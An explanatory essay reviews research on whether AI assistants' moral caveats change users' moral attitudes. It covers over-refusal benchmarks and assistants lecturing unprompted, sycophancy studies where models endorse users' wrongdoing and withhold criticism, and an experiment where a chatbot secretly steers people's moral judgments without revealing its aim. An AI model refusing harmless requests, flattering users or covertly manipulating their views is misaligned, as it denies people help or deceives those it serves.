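If the same pattern holds for recipes, an assistant's ethical and practical caveats would have opposite effects. Compared with a plain recipe, a remark about the suffering of ducks would make diners see foie gras as more of a moral issue, while a remark about its price would make them see it as slightly less of one. An assistant that often mentions cost and seldom mentions ethics could even make food less of a moral issue overall, and a researcher who counted only its ethical remarks would wrongly conclude that it had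 moralized food.

This inference calls for caution for two reasons. No group in these experiments read moral and practical drawbacks together, so we can't tell from the results whether their effects would cancel out in a single reply. The practical messages also covered only money and efficiency. Practical warnings about illness or injury might work differently, since dyadic morality predicts that they can make people see an issue as moral.

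The results also show why these experiments need a neutral group. In the second experiment, the gap in moral conviction between readers of the moral and practical messages was 0.37, and 0.15 of that came from the practical message lowering conviction. Kodapanakkal and colleagues criticize a 2008 experiment by Marietta for lacking a control group. Marietta found that moral rhetoric led to more absolutist reasoning than pragmatic rhetoric did, but couldn't tell which of the two had the effect. Comparing an assistant that moralizes with one that talks about price, without a neutral group, would have the same problem.

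The participants also already saw these technologies as fairly moral issues. Their average moral conviction at the start was between 4.65 and 5 out of 7, so the experiments mostly measured moral amplification. They don't show that the same messages could produce moral recognition in someone who had seen hiring software as a purely technical matter or foie gras as just food.

### Three courses about meat

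Feinberg and colleagues tested their push-pull model by following people through courses that presented the killing of animals for food as a moral problem. They chose meat as the topic because they thought few people already moralized it.

The first was a real introductory psychology course at the University of Toronto Scarborough. The professor regularly talked about cruelty to animals in research and about the mental abilities of animals that people eat. Halfway through the course, students had to write an opinion piece on whether humans should eat meat. Students who wanted to major in psychology had to take the course, so it probably didn't attract an unusual number of animal lovers.

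The students answered questions about meat in three waves: in the first week, after the assignment and after the course. Of the 611 who answered at least once, only 135 answered all three times. The researchers statistically sorted these 135 into groups by how their scores changed. One group of 48 moralized, with scores rising by 0.57 points per wave on a five-point scale. Another 40 started with high scores and stayed there, and the remaining 47 hardly changed. Weighting each group's change by its size gives an average rise of about 0.18 points per wave.

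For the other two studies, the researchers made their own month-long course and recruited American meat-eaters online. The course had seven sessions, with four or five days between them in the first of these studies. Participants answered questionnaires in four sessions and watched videos about the suffering of farm animals in the three sessions between those.

Of the 239 people who finished the first of these video studies, 57 moralized, rising by 0.41 points per wave. Another 46 did not change significantly (a slope of 0.05), and 136 declined slightly, by 0.05 points per wave. Feinberg and colleagues interpret the decline as reactance and point out that more people reacted against the videos than moralized.

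That is true if one counts people, but the average went the other way because the rises were so much larger than the falls:

(57 × 0.41 + 46 × 0.05 − 136 × 0.05) ÷ 239 ≈ 0.08 points per wave

The average person's score rose by about 0.24 points over the three steps from the first questionnaire to the last. A typical moralizer's score rose by 1.23 points over the month, while a typical decliner's fell by 0.15.

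The second video study admitted only people who often ate meat and had said that eating it was "not at all" immoral. Of the 912 who qualified, 350 finished. The three groups again rose steeply (0.33 points per wave), rose slightly (0.08) and declined slightly (−0.05). The printed group sizes add up to only 288, so the exact average is uncertain. If only one group's size is wrong, the average rise was between 0.04 and 0.11 points per wave, close to the result of the first video study.

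These averages are weak evidence that the videos caused the change, because no control group spent the month watching something else. Being asked four times whether meat is a moral issue could lead people to think it is, or bore them into giving lower ratings. Also, about 45 percent of those invited to the first video study and 62 percent of those who qualified for the second didn't finish. If people who found the videos preachy were more likely to leave, the results would make the course look more effective than it was.

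The number of moralizers is less reliable than the average because the study sorted people by whether their scores rose. If all 239 people had answered at random four times, this procedure could have picked out some whose scores happened to rise. Feinberg and colleagues reply that random error would be unlikely to produce a steady rise across several measures at once. This is a good reason to think that some people really did moralize meat, but it doesn't establish that 57 did.

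Their scale also mixed different judgments. Participants answered some questions about whether their view of meat reflected core moral beliefs, and others about whether eating meat was immoral or whether they "just knew" it was wrong. A rise in the score could therefore partly reflect a harsher judgment of eating meat. Some people who initially said that eating meat was "not at all" immoral may already have seen it as a moral question.

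In all three studies, people were more likely to moralize eating meat if they felt emotions such as guilt and disgust about it, or if they connected it with moral principles they already held (Rozin's moral piggybacking). Each predicted moralization independently of the other. People who found meat tastier moralized it less. In the last study, the odds of moralizing nearly tripled with each extra point on a five-point scale of how central being moral was to a person's identity.

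In the first video study, the moralizers also reported more willingness to become vegetarian, averaging 2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.33 among the decliners. Feinberg and colleagues didn't follow up with participants after the course, so they couldn't say whether the new views lasted.

An average effect can therefore hide large differences between people. If an assistant's caveats had a similar pattern of effects, most users would be unmoved or slightly annoyed, while a minority who cared a lot about being moral would change their minds substantially. A small average change could then matter more for society than it seems to, because the people who moralize an issue are also the most willing to press others about it. In the last study, participants who moralized the issue were more willing than the others to protest, donate money and contact officials to oppose killing animals for meat.

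### Pictures, emotions and very short messages

Photographs can apparently moralize an issue much faster than a course can. In *Moralization Through Moral Shock*, Wisneski and Skitka (2017) studied attitudes to abortion by giving people what looked like a recognition test. Pictures and words flashed on a screen, and participants had to identify as quickly as they could whether each was a picture or a word. Depending on the group, the six pictures showed aborted fetuses, abused animals, disgusting things such as overflowing toilets, or everyday objects such as chairs. Some people saw each picture for 14 milliseconds, too briefly to be aware of what it showed, and others for 250 milliseconds.

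The participants then answered questions about abortion in what they believed was an unrelated study. Only those who had consciously seen the pictures of fetuses had stronger moral conviction about abortion than the control group. The pictures of animals and toilets were also disgusting but did not have this effect, and none of the pictures changed how important people thought abortion was. A second study repeated the result and found that disgust, rather than anger or perceived harm, explained the increase.

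Those six pictures appeared for a second and a half in total. So even a very short message can strengthen moral conviction, at least for a while, if it is shocking enough and about the issue itself.

Later work has made the role of emotion less certain. In a large preregistered experiment, Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan (2020, *The roles of disgust and harm perception in political attitude moralization*) tried to make some people disgusted and others angry. They measured the same people's moral conviction before and after, and found no effect. The result provides little evidence about disgust, because they failed to make people disgusted. They did make people angry, so it is some evidence against the idea that anger is enough to make people see an issue as moral.

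When Wisneski and colleagues explored the data further, they found that perceiving harm predicted which people moralized, but disgust, anger and sadness did not. This is nearly the reverse of the abortion result. It is a reason to doubt that disgust is the main cause of moralization, but it doesn't prove that harm is, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

The results of Kodapanakkal and colleagues also leave open whether perceived harm or emotion makes people see an issue as moral, because their moral messages both concerned harm and aroused anger and disgust. The question matters for assistants because their caveats usually mention harm in a calm tone.

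The experiment with messages closest in length to an assistant's caveat found no moralization. According to Kodapanakkal and colleagues, Van Zant and Moore in 2015 gave people moral, pragmatic or ambiguous justifications for policies and found no difference in how much people moralized them. Kodapanakkal and colleagues suggest that the messages were too brief. The title of Van Zant and Moore's paper, *Leaders' use of moral justifications increases policy support*, suggests that a short moral remark can still change what people favour without changing whether they see it as a moral issue.

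A null result like this is hard to interpret because the true effect could be very small. Kodapanakkal and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. Detecting an effect a tenth as large would take a hundred times as many people, or about 50,000 per group, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. Few psychology experiments come close to that size, but a company that runs an assistant could easily conduct one.

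Moral arguments may also be less persuasive than non-moral ones on ordinary topics. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019) gave people messages that opposed their views, such as an argument that recycling is harmful and immoral. Moral arguments were more persuasive than non-moral ones when people had based their original attitude on moral concerns, but less persuasive when the attitude had less of a moral basis.

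On this evidence, an assistant trying to talk someone out of foie gras would be more persuasive if it mentioned the price to a person who saw food as a matter of taste, and how the ducks are treated to a person who already had moral qualms. But Luttrell and colleagues measured persuasion, and a message that fails to persuade can still make someone see the issue as moral. A diner might read about the ducks, decide that eating them is acceptable and order the foie gras, yet see it as a moral choice from then on.

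### Moralization during political disputes

Outside the laboratory, people hear moral messages from many sources for weeks at a time. Elections are convenient to study because researchers know in advance when the messages will intensify.

Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka (2015), in *Moralization and the 2012 U.S. Presidential Election Campaign*, surveyed 1,513 American voters in September 2012 and fewer than half of them again shortly before election day. Moral conviction about the candidate they opposed rose by an average of 0.24 points on a five-point scale, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Conviction about the candidate they supported rose by an average of 0.02 points, indistinguishable from no change. Both changes varied widely between individuals.

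Enthusiasm in September predicted a rise in moral conviction about people's own candidate, just as hostility did for the opposing candidate. The influence seemed to run both ways, since people with strong conviction in September also tended to become more enthusiastic or hostile later. Beliefs about how much harm the opposing candidate would do didn't predict a rise in conviction. But nearly everyone expected a lot of harm, with average ratings above 6 on a seven-point scale, so there was little variation to predict from.

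On average, moral conviction about one candidate rose modestly over several weeks of advertisements, debates and arguments, while moral conviction about the other did not rise. But many voters had probably made up their minds before September, and there was no comparison group that went without a campaign. These results therefore don't show that constant moral messages have little effect on people who have not yet formed a view.

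Opponents' conduct may moralize an issue more than their arguments do. D'Amore, van Zomeren and Koudenburg (2021), in *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, ran three experiments with 823 people in the Netherlands on Zwarte Piet, the helper of Saint Nicholas whom people traditionally play in blackface at a children's festival. All participants opposed changing the character. They read an invented news story about activists who wanted to replace him. In one version the activists planned a tolerant public debate, and in the other they planned intimidation and, if necessary, violence.

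Both versions gave the same moral reason for the change, that the black face perpetuates racism. Yet people who read about the hostile activists had stronger moral conviction afterwards than those who read the other version, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.17 points on a five-point scale in the three experiments, after adjusting for their earlier answers. Anger, contempt and disgust towards the activists accounted for the difference. The participants disagreed with the activists, so they had moralized their opposition to the activists' cause.

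D'Amore and colleagues didn't include a neutral story, and the peaceful version seems to have had some effect too. Conviction rose by 0.13 to 0.16 points among people who read about hostile activists and fell by 0.20, 0.11 and 0.02 points among those who read about peaceful ones. Some of the difference may therefore have come from the peaceful story reassuring readers. Similarly, if an assistant mentions campaigners against foie gras, its portrayal of them might influence a diner more than what it says about ducks.

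*New research unravels the troubling link between polarization and attitude moralization* (Dolan, 2024) describes how D'Amore and the same co-authors then studied the 2020 US presidential election. They questioned supporters of Joe Biden and Donald Trump four times, from a month before the election until just after the inauguration. Each time, participants reacted to recent statements or actions by the other side and reported their moral conviction on issues such as climate policy and mask mandates.

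People's moral conviction tended to rise when they saw more intent to harm in the other side than before, or felt more anger, contempt and disgust. They were more likely to react this way when they had come to see society as more divided, or when their own circle had become more uniform politically. This was true of both candidates' supporters. Stronger moral conviction also predicted that people would later see more polarization, so the two could reinforce each other. D'Amore told Dolan that this last finding was exploratory, and that polarization and moralization could also weaken at times, such as after the election.

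The University of Groningen's *When disagreements become moral battlegrounds* (2025) describes the same process across D'Amore's studies and identifies media reports of apparently malicious opponents as the trigger. Someone cooking alone from a recipe usually has no opponents in mind, so this route to moralization is more plausible when people ask an assistant about a divisive topic, such as electric cars or vaccines, than when they ask about pastry. The difference would shrink if food became a sign of political loyalty.

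### How closely these messages resemble an assistant's caveat

Most of these messages were longer or more intense than a remark under a recipe, and no experiment repeated one short remark many times.

| Message | Length | Intensity | Apparent purpose | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawbacks of a technology (Kodapanakkal and colleagues) | Description, arguments and an example | Moderate | To argue against the technology | Once |
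| Videos about meat (Feinberg and colleagues) | Three sessions of videos | High | To change views of meat | Three times in about a month |
| Pictures of fetuses (Wisneski and Skitka) | A second and a half in total | Extreme | To test recognition | Once |
| News about activists (D'Amore and colleagues) | One news story | High in the hostile version | To report news | Once |
| An assistant's ethical caveat | Often a sentence or two | Usually mild | To qualify help that the user requested | Possibly hundreds of times |

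The messages about technology are the nearest match overall to an assistant's ethical comments. They were calm, written arguments that people read quickly. In the second experiment, the whole session took about three minutes, including the questions. But the arguments still included several points and an example. An assistant usually doesn't go into that much detail unless the user asks a follow-up question, which shows an interest in the subject that most users lack.

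The difference in attention could matter as much as the difference in length. Participants in these experiments were paid to read the message or had to watch it for a study, and they often knew that questions would follow. Someone who wants a recipe has a reason to skip an ethical caveat. But the videos were so obviously meant to change people's minds that they may have provoked more reactance than a less noticeable caveat would.

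The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of repetition. Kodapanakkal and colleagues suggest that repeated messages might have larger effects, but they didn't test this. The video courses come closest to testing it, but their average rise of roughly 0.04 to 0.11 points per wave followed sessions of distressing footage.

Small effects from repeated caveats could add up only if each one lasted until the next caveat, and these experiments provide little evidence on whether they do. Most measured moral conviction within minutes of the message. In the first video course, however, the next questionnaire came several days after each video session, so any rise measured then had lasted at least four or five days. A daily user of an assistant could read several more caveats in that time.

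## How often assistants moralize, and what their developers tell them to do

Small effects can add up only if people encounter moral remarks often. That depends on how much people use assistants and how often the replies moralize, but only usage is fairly well documented. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that about 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 per user.

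If one ChatGPT reply in a thousand had contained ethical commentary, users would have received 18 million such remarks a week in total, but the average user would have seen one only about every nine months. At one reply in twenty, the average user would have seen more than one a week and reached 200 in about three years. Repetition would have had much chance to affect any one person only at the higher rate.

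No study appears to have taken a large sample of harmless everyday requests and counted how many replies add a moral caveat. Researchers have counted how often assistants refuse requests and how often they approve of what users do.

### What researchers have counted

Refusals are the easiest to count. In 2023 Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of them, and OpenAI's GPT-4 refused well under a tenth. A year later Cui, Chiang and colleagues released *OR-Bench*, with 80,000 such prompts in ten categories, including violence, privacy and unethical behaviour. Models that refused harmful requests more often generally refused harmless ones more often too.

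Over-refusal then became much rarer, at least by developers' own measurements. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each refused fewer than one in 200 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Newer models have since replaced both.

These tests reveal little about ethical commentary. Their prompts were chosen to look dangerous, and requests for recipes or travel plans seldom do. The headline scores also don't separate refusals that give a moral reason from refusals that give none. A model could score perfectly by answering every prompt, even if it added a short moral lecture to each answer.

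*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) comes closer to ordinary use. The researchers started with 700,000 anonymized conversations with Claude from one week and kept about 308,000 that involved some subjective judgment. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 percent of these, reframed them in 6.6 percent and strongly resisted them in 3.0 percent, or about 1.3 percent of the original sample. It resisted mostly when users asked for unethical content or expressed moral nihilism.

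The rate of moral caveats could be lower than that, because Claude can resist a user for non-moral reasons such as accuracy. It could also be higher, because Claude can willingly help with a dinner menu and still add a moral comment about the ducks.

There is even less evidence about which subjects attract commentary. Developers' examples of moralizing replies concern tobacco, dog breeders, a national holiday and erotica, which suggests they expect problems with such subjects. Users' complaints add other cases. In *Product feedback about unsolicited advice*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user describes asking ChatGPT to draft a message connected with a dating website, getting opinions about what to say instead, and arguing with it for over an hour. Such complaints show that unwanted advice still happens, but not how often, because people don't post about the drafts that contain none.

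### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, divides questions much as Skitka and colleagues divide attitudes. If a user mentions liking anchovy ice cream, the assistant should chat casually and respect the user's taste. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance.

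Many requests could belong to either kind, so OpenAI gives examples. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply mentions practical obstacles, such as heavy regulation and strong competition, and then provides the plan. OpenAI treats it as a violation to begin the reply with ethical questions for the user to consider.

Another user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. OpenAI rejects a reply that recommends adoption under the heading "Ethical considerations" and mentions puppy mills, because an "overly moralistic tone" might alienate people who have valid reasons to choose a breeder. The approved reply drops the moral verdict but begins by pointing out that adoption can save a life. A reader who had been thinking only about breeds and prices would learn that an animal's life may be at stake, and according to dyadic morality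 that could be enough for them to see the choice as a moral one.

OpenAI wants its assistant to stay neutral mainly because an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". OpenAI also worries that an assistant that avoids certain topics in millions of conversations might shut some viewpoints out of public life. OpenAI's rules forbid the assistant to enforce morality.

The assistant should still state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It should also refuse to help a user who has shown they intend to do something illicit, though without shaming them for asking. If a user is thinking of joining the Islamic State group, the assistant should discourage this, but even then in a "non-moralizing, non-lecturing manner". In one approved example, however, the assistant declines to write "no white people" in a roommate ad and explains that this would be discriminatory, which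 most readers would take as a moral reason.

Developers and users can also override the default neutrality on moral questions, so a company could use OpenAI's models to build an assistant that argues for one side. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, who may therefore get more cautious responses than adults do.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly lists "lecturing or moralizing when no one asked" among the familiar failures of over-caution, along with needless caveats and refusals that cite unlikely harms. In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, because Claude serves people on different sides of deep moral divides. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it said it wanted Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults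 capable of deciding what is good for them".

Anthropic's exceptions depend more on judgment than OpenAI's do. The company prefers to explain its reasons to Claude and reserves fixed rules for a few very dangerous matters, such as help with biological weapons. Claude should generally put being ethical ahead of being helpful when the two conflict. A serious enough harm could therefore justify a moral remark that the user didn't want, and Claude has to decide which harms are serious enough. Thoughtful people would disagree about whether force-feeding ducks is one of them.

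Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the rules usually describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, and that training sometimes teaches a model things the company didn't intend. The rules are therefore better evidence of what developers want than of how their models behave. They also suggest that models used to lecture people fairly often, since both companies thought they had to forbid it.

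### How training produces caution or flattery

Developers commonly train assistants partly on human ratings. Raters compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model.

Many reward models give each reply a score, r, and assume that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B with this probability:

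1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer a reply with a compliment to the same reply without one. The compliment then adds ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2 points, to the reply's score. Because the reply with the compliment scores higher every time, training on even this slight preference pushes the assistant towards including a compliment in every reply, not just 55 percent of them, unless something else in the training counteracts this.

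Caution can become a habit in the same way. If raters are told to count a harmful answer as a grave error and an unnecessary warning as a small one, a warning is the safer choice whenever a request looks at all risky. But raters judging advice about their own quarrels may prefer the reply that takes their side. An assistant trained on both kinds of rating could lecture a user about tobacco and then assure the same user that their sister is responsible for her own hurt feelings.

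Developers can change what raters reward. Business Insider reported in 2025 that contractors who rate chatbots' replies had instructions to flag "preachy" ones, which should make moralizing less common. Anthropic also has Claude write training conversations and rank possible replies with the constitution as a guide, so a written rule against lecturing can influence training without going through human raters.

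### Assistants that approve too readily

There is good evidence that assistants hardly criticize at all on some subjects, which complicates the worry that they moralize too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Among replies that took an explicit position, they measured the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

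On 3,027 general questions about personal and social matters, people's replies endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The models' rate was 48 percent higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points and would put it at about 87 percent. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed the action 47 percent of the time.

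HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes one of the Reddit cases, an ordinary matter in which a person found no bins in a park and hung bags of rubbish on a tree at the entrance. The most popular human reply moralized, telling the person that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o didn't moralize, but called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins regrettable.

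The figures from Cheng and colleagues can also be used to estimate roughly how often models disapprove. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general questions counted as taking an explicit position. If 87 percent of those endorsed the user's action, about 115 did not, or 4 percent of all the replies. This is a poor measure of ethical commentary because it includes purely practical disapproval, such as advice not to quit a job before finding another, and leaves out moral asides in replies that otherwise approved or took no position. But it suggests that open disapproval is uncommon even when people ask for advice about their lives.

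The same researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was, on a seven-point scale, among people who got the supportive version.

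| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support. Yet people rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use the same model again. Training an assistant on such ratings would make it flatter users more.

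Neither a warmer tone nor the stated source significantly affected how much the replies changed people's judgments of the conflict, although participants trusted the replies less when they believed an AI had written them. This is relevant to the second step in the argument about moralization, that people absorb the commentary. Users might place less trust in an assistant's moral remarks and still be influenced by them.

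The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. The criticism was severe; in one experiment, the model was instructed to regard the user's actions as "morally unacceptable". The results could therefore be read instead as evidence that an assistant that moralizes can make people feel guiltier and more willing to apologize. Either way, they concern moral verdicts on the participants' own conduct in situations, such as a quarrel with a friend, that participants presumably already knew were moral matters.

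Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies, but people often read them as implied approval. If this is also true of recipes, an assistant that gives a foie gras recipe without comment isn't quite neutral. A diner who was already uneasy might take the silence as a sign that nobody minds, and come to see eating the dish as a little less of a moral issue.

Flattery might strengthen users' moral conviction. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, said that sycophancy was making users "more morally dogmatic", according to HealthDay. The experiments measured whether people thought they were right, not their moral conviction, so they don't quite establish this. But someone whose assistant always agrees that the neighbours are behaving outrageously could come to see a dispute about a hedge as a matter of principle, even if the assistant never offers ethical commentary.

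Quarrels are also a small part of what people bring to assistants. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection. But Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice, and nearly a third of teenagers had talked to AI instead of a person about something serious.

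### Criticism that models keep from users

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared each model with itself, which ruled out the possibility that models approve of users only because they have lower standards than people on Reddit. They asked seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator" in 200 posts about personal conflicts, using five different wordings and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent each model the same posts with no instructions, as if the user were describing their own behaviour.

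In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as someone who had been nasty to people in college, told nobody, and pushed the other jurors towards a conviction. A model called the juror's conduct highly unethical and possibly illegal when asked about the post's narrator. When the user seemed to be the juror, the model said the experience must have been surprising and added mildly that disclosing the connection might have been better.

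Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7 percent of its critical verdicts when it replied to the user directly, the smallest share of the seven models. Llama 3.3 withheld the most, at 46.3 percent, and GPT-5 withheld 40.6 percent. The models rarely changed in the other direction. GPT-5 criticized users directly in only 3.5 percent of the cases where it had cleared the narrator, and Claude never did.

Combining these percentages with the models' original verdicts shows that 68 percent of Claude's direct replies still implied that the user was wrong, as did 47.5 percent of Llama's and 43.5 percent of GPT-5's. People post in that forum to find out whether they behaved badly, so these rates are far above any plausible rate for everyday requests, and the verdicts aren't ethical commentary because users asked for them.

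Li and colleagues treat the comment on the narrator as the model's independent judgment and the softer reply as the departure from it. This is reasonable, though asking for a comment on somebody's actions may invite fault-finding. Claude found the narrator at fault in 94 percent of the posts and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 58 percent, so at least one model's verdicts are a poor guide to how badly these people behaved. Some of the gap between the comment and the softer reply may come from models judging strangers too harshly.

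The models became gentler still when the instructions mentioned the user's mood. Mentioning loneliness raised the share of critical verdicts that models withheld by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. On 400 posts that expressed unpopular opinions instead of describing conflicts, models hardly ever switched from disagreeing to agreeing. They more often conceded that the user had a point, or changed the subject and took no position.

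The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have been trying to reduce sycophancy. In its rules, for instance, OpenAI asks for a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". Current models may therefore be franker, but if something like this pattern persists, ethical commentary will probably be rarest where users have revealed most about themselves and more common where they have revealed little, as when they ask for a recipe.

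### What people would have heard otherwise

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the psychologist Ben Tappin (2026) objects to the conclusion that sycophantic assistants do harm. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a condemning one, and models' replies with those of advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. Most people with a grievance would otherwise have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might have taken their side even more eagerly than a chatbot does. An assistant's effect depends on what it replaces, so the choice of comparison can change the direction of the effect as well as its size.

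Tappin illustrates this with an experiment on loneliness. People who chatted with an AI model for 15 minutes felt less lonely afterwards, while people who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not. Talking to an anonymous stranger online reduced loneliness about as much as the chatbot did, so whether the chatbot looks beneficial depends on what it is compared with.

Moral caveats should also be compared with what the person would otherwise have read or heard. Someone who asks an assistant for a foie gras recipe would probably have opened a cookbook or searched the web instead. Most cookbooks don't discuss the treatment of ducks, so even an occasional caveat would add to the moral comment this person encounters. Someone who would have asked a vegetarian sister might hear much less moral comment from the assistant. And someone who would have posted about a family quarrel on Reddit,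 where strangers pass moral judgment for entertainment, gets a far gentler response from a chatbot.

Assistants could therefore moralize some parts of life and de-moralize others. Food, shopping and travel would be the most likely to become more moralized, because the older sources on them were mostly practical. Personal conflicts would be the most likely to become less moralized. This depends on a guess about what assistants replace, and Tappin points out that good evidence on that is scarce and hard to collect. The comparison also changes as more people use assistants, because a friend someone would have called may be talking to a chatbot too, or may pass on what a chatbot said.

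Developers face a narrower question that is much easier to test. A company deciding whether its assistant should mention the ducks needs to know only how users who see the remark differ from similar users who don't. It could find out by randomly choosing which users see the remark. The company would then learn what the remark does, but not whether using assistants makes people moralize more.

### Which moral concerns models stress

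The effect on society also depends on whether assistants all push users toward the same moral views. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies a survey that American adults had answered about a decade earlier. Respondents read 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour and rate how wrong each one is from 0 to 4. The survey is based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

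The models ranked the behaviours roughly as people did. On average, though, they judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the public did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty offences, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. American liberals differ from conservatives in a similar way, giving more weight to care and fairness than to the other concerns. Each company's larger and more capable models were generally further from the public's answers.

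OpenAI's models were especially lenient about loyalty, while those from xAI, Meta and DeepSeek tended to be closer to the public. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, since they rest on one small survey and one sample of people, and all the models are now old.

The survey also included behaviour that is merely unconventional, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Models from most of the companies rated these items about 0 on average, or "not at all wrong". Only the models from xAI and Meta rated them as harshly as people did, or more harshly. This is some evidence against the idea that models moralize everything, although their ratings when asked directly may not predict whether they add unprompted moral comments to something like a recipe.

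If models' remarks follow the same pattern as their ratings, an assistant that comments on foie gras will usually mention the birds' suffering. It will seldom mention loyalty to a regional tradition or respect for the grandmother whose recipe it is, though some diners would consider those moral concerns too. Remarks would vary somewhat between assistants, but most users would hear more about harm and fairness than about loyalty and respect, and assistants would leave out conservative users' moral concerns more often than those of liberal users.

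## Experiments in which chatbots change moral judgments

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a chatbot can change people's moral judgments within minutes. In most of their experiments, the chatbot was either instructed to change people's minds or advised them on a dilemma they had to resolve, neither of which applies when someone asks for a recipe. The experiments therefore show what effect an AI's words can have under favourable conditions and give some idea of how long it lasts.

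### Five minutes with a chatbot that steers

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the worry about assistants. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults judged eight short scenes of moderately bad behaviour. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In others, a man loudly tells his wife that her dinner tastes awful, and a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. Some people would regard a few of these scenes as bad manners or a family's own business.

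Participants rated each scene from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and also rated how much punishment the person deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its typed replies, before rating the scene again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot had instructions to steer participants toward a lower rating if their first was above 5 and a higher one if it was below 5. If the first rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. For the other four scenes, the control, the chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenes again.

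The chatbot steered people gently. Its instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach and told it to avoid accusations and never reveal its aim. To make people stricter, it brought up foreseeable harm, lasting consequences and the duties that come with a role, mostly by asking questions. To make them more lenient, it brought up motives, pressure and chances to put things right.

These are the average immorality ratings among people who completed the follow-up:

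| Scenes | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steered towards a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Steered towards a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the intended direction both ways, and they had not moved back after two weeks. Views on punishment changed much less consistently.

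Teng and colleagues report very large effects, with a Cohen's d of up to 1.58 straight after the chat and above 2 at the follow-up, and conclude that the influence grew stronger with time. These values are almost certainly a mistake. When the same people answer twice, researchers often calculate d by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. The paper's own p-values make sense only if the numbers it gives as d are those standard deviations, before any division. For the scenes steered towards a stricter view, the correct calculation straight after the chat would be:

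1.25 ÷ 1.576 ≈ 0.79

Two weeks later, d would be 1.48 ÷ 2.269, or about 0.65. The number in the paper rose because people's changes had become more varied, but greater variation makes the effect smaller. For the scenes steered towards leniency, d is about 0.6 both times. In the direct comparison with the control scenes, d was about 0.49 after the chat and 0.31 at the follow-up. These effects are still respectable for five minutes of conversation, but they show no sign that the influence strengthened.

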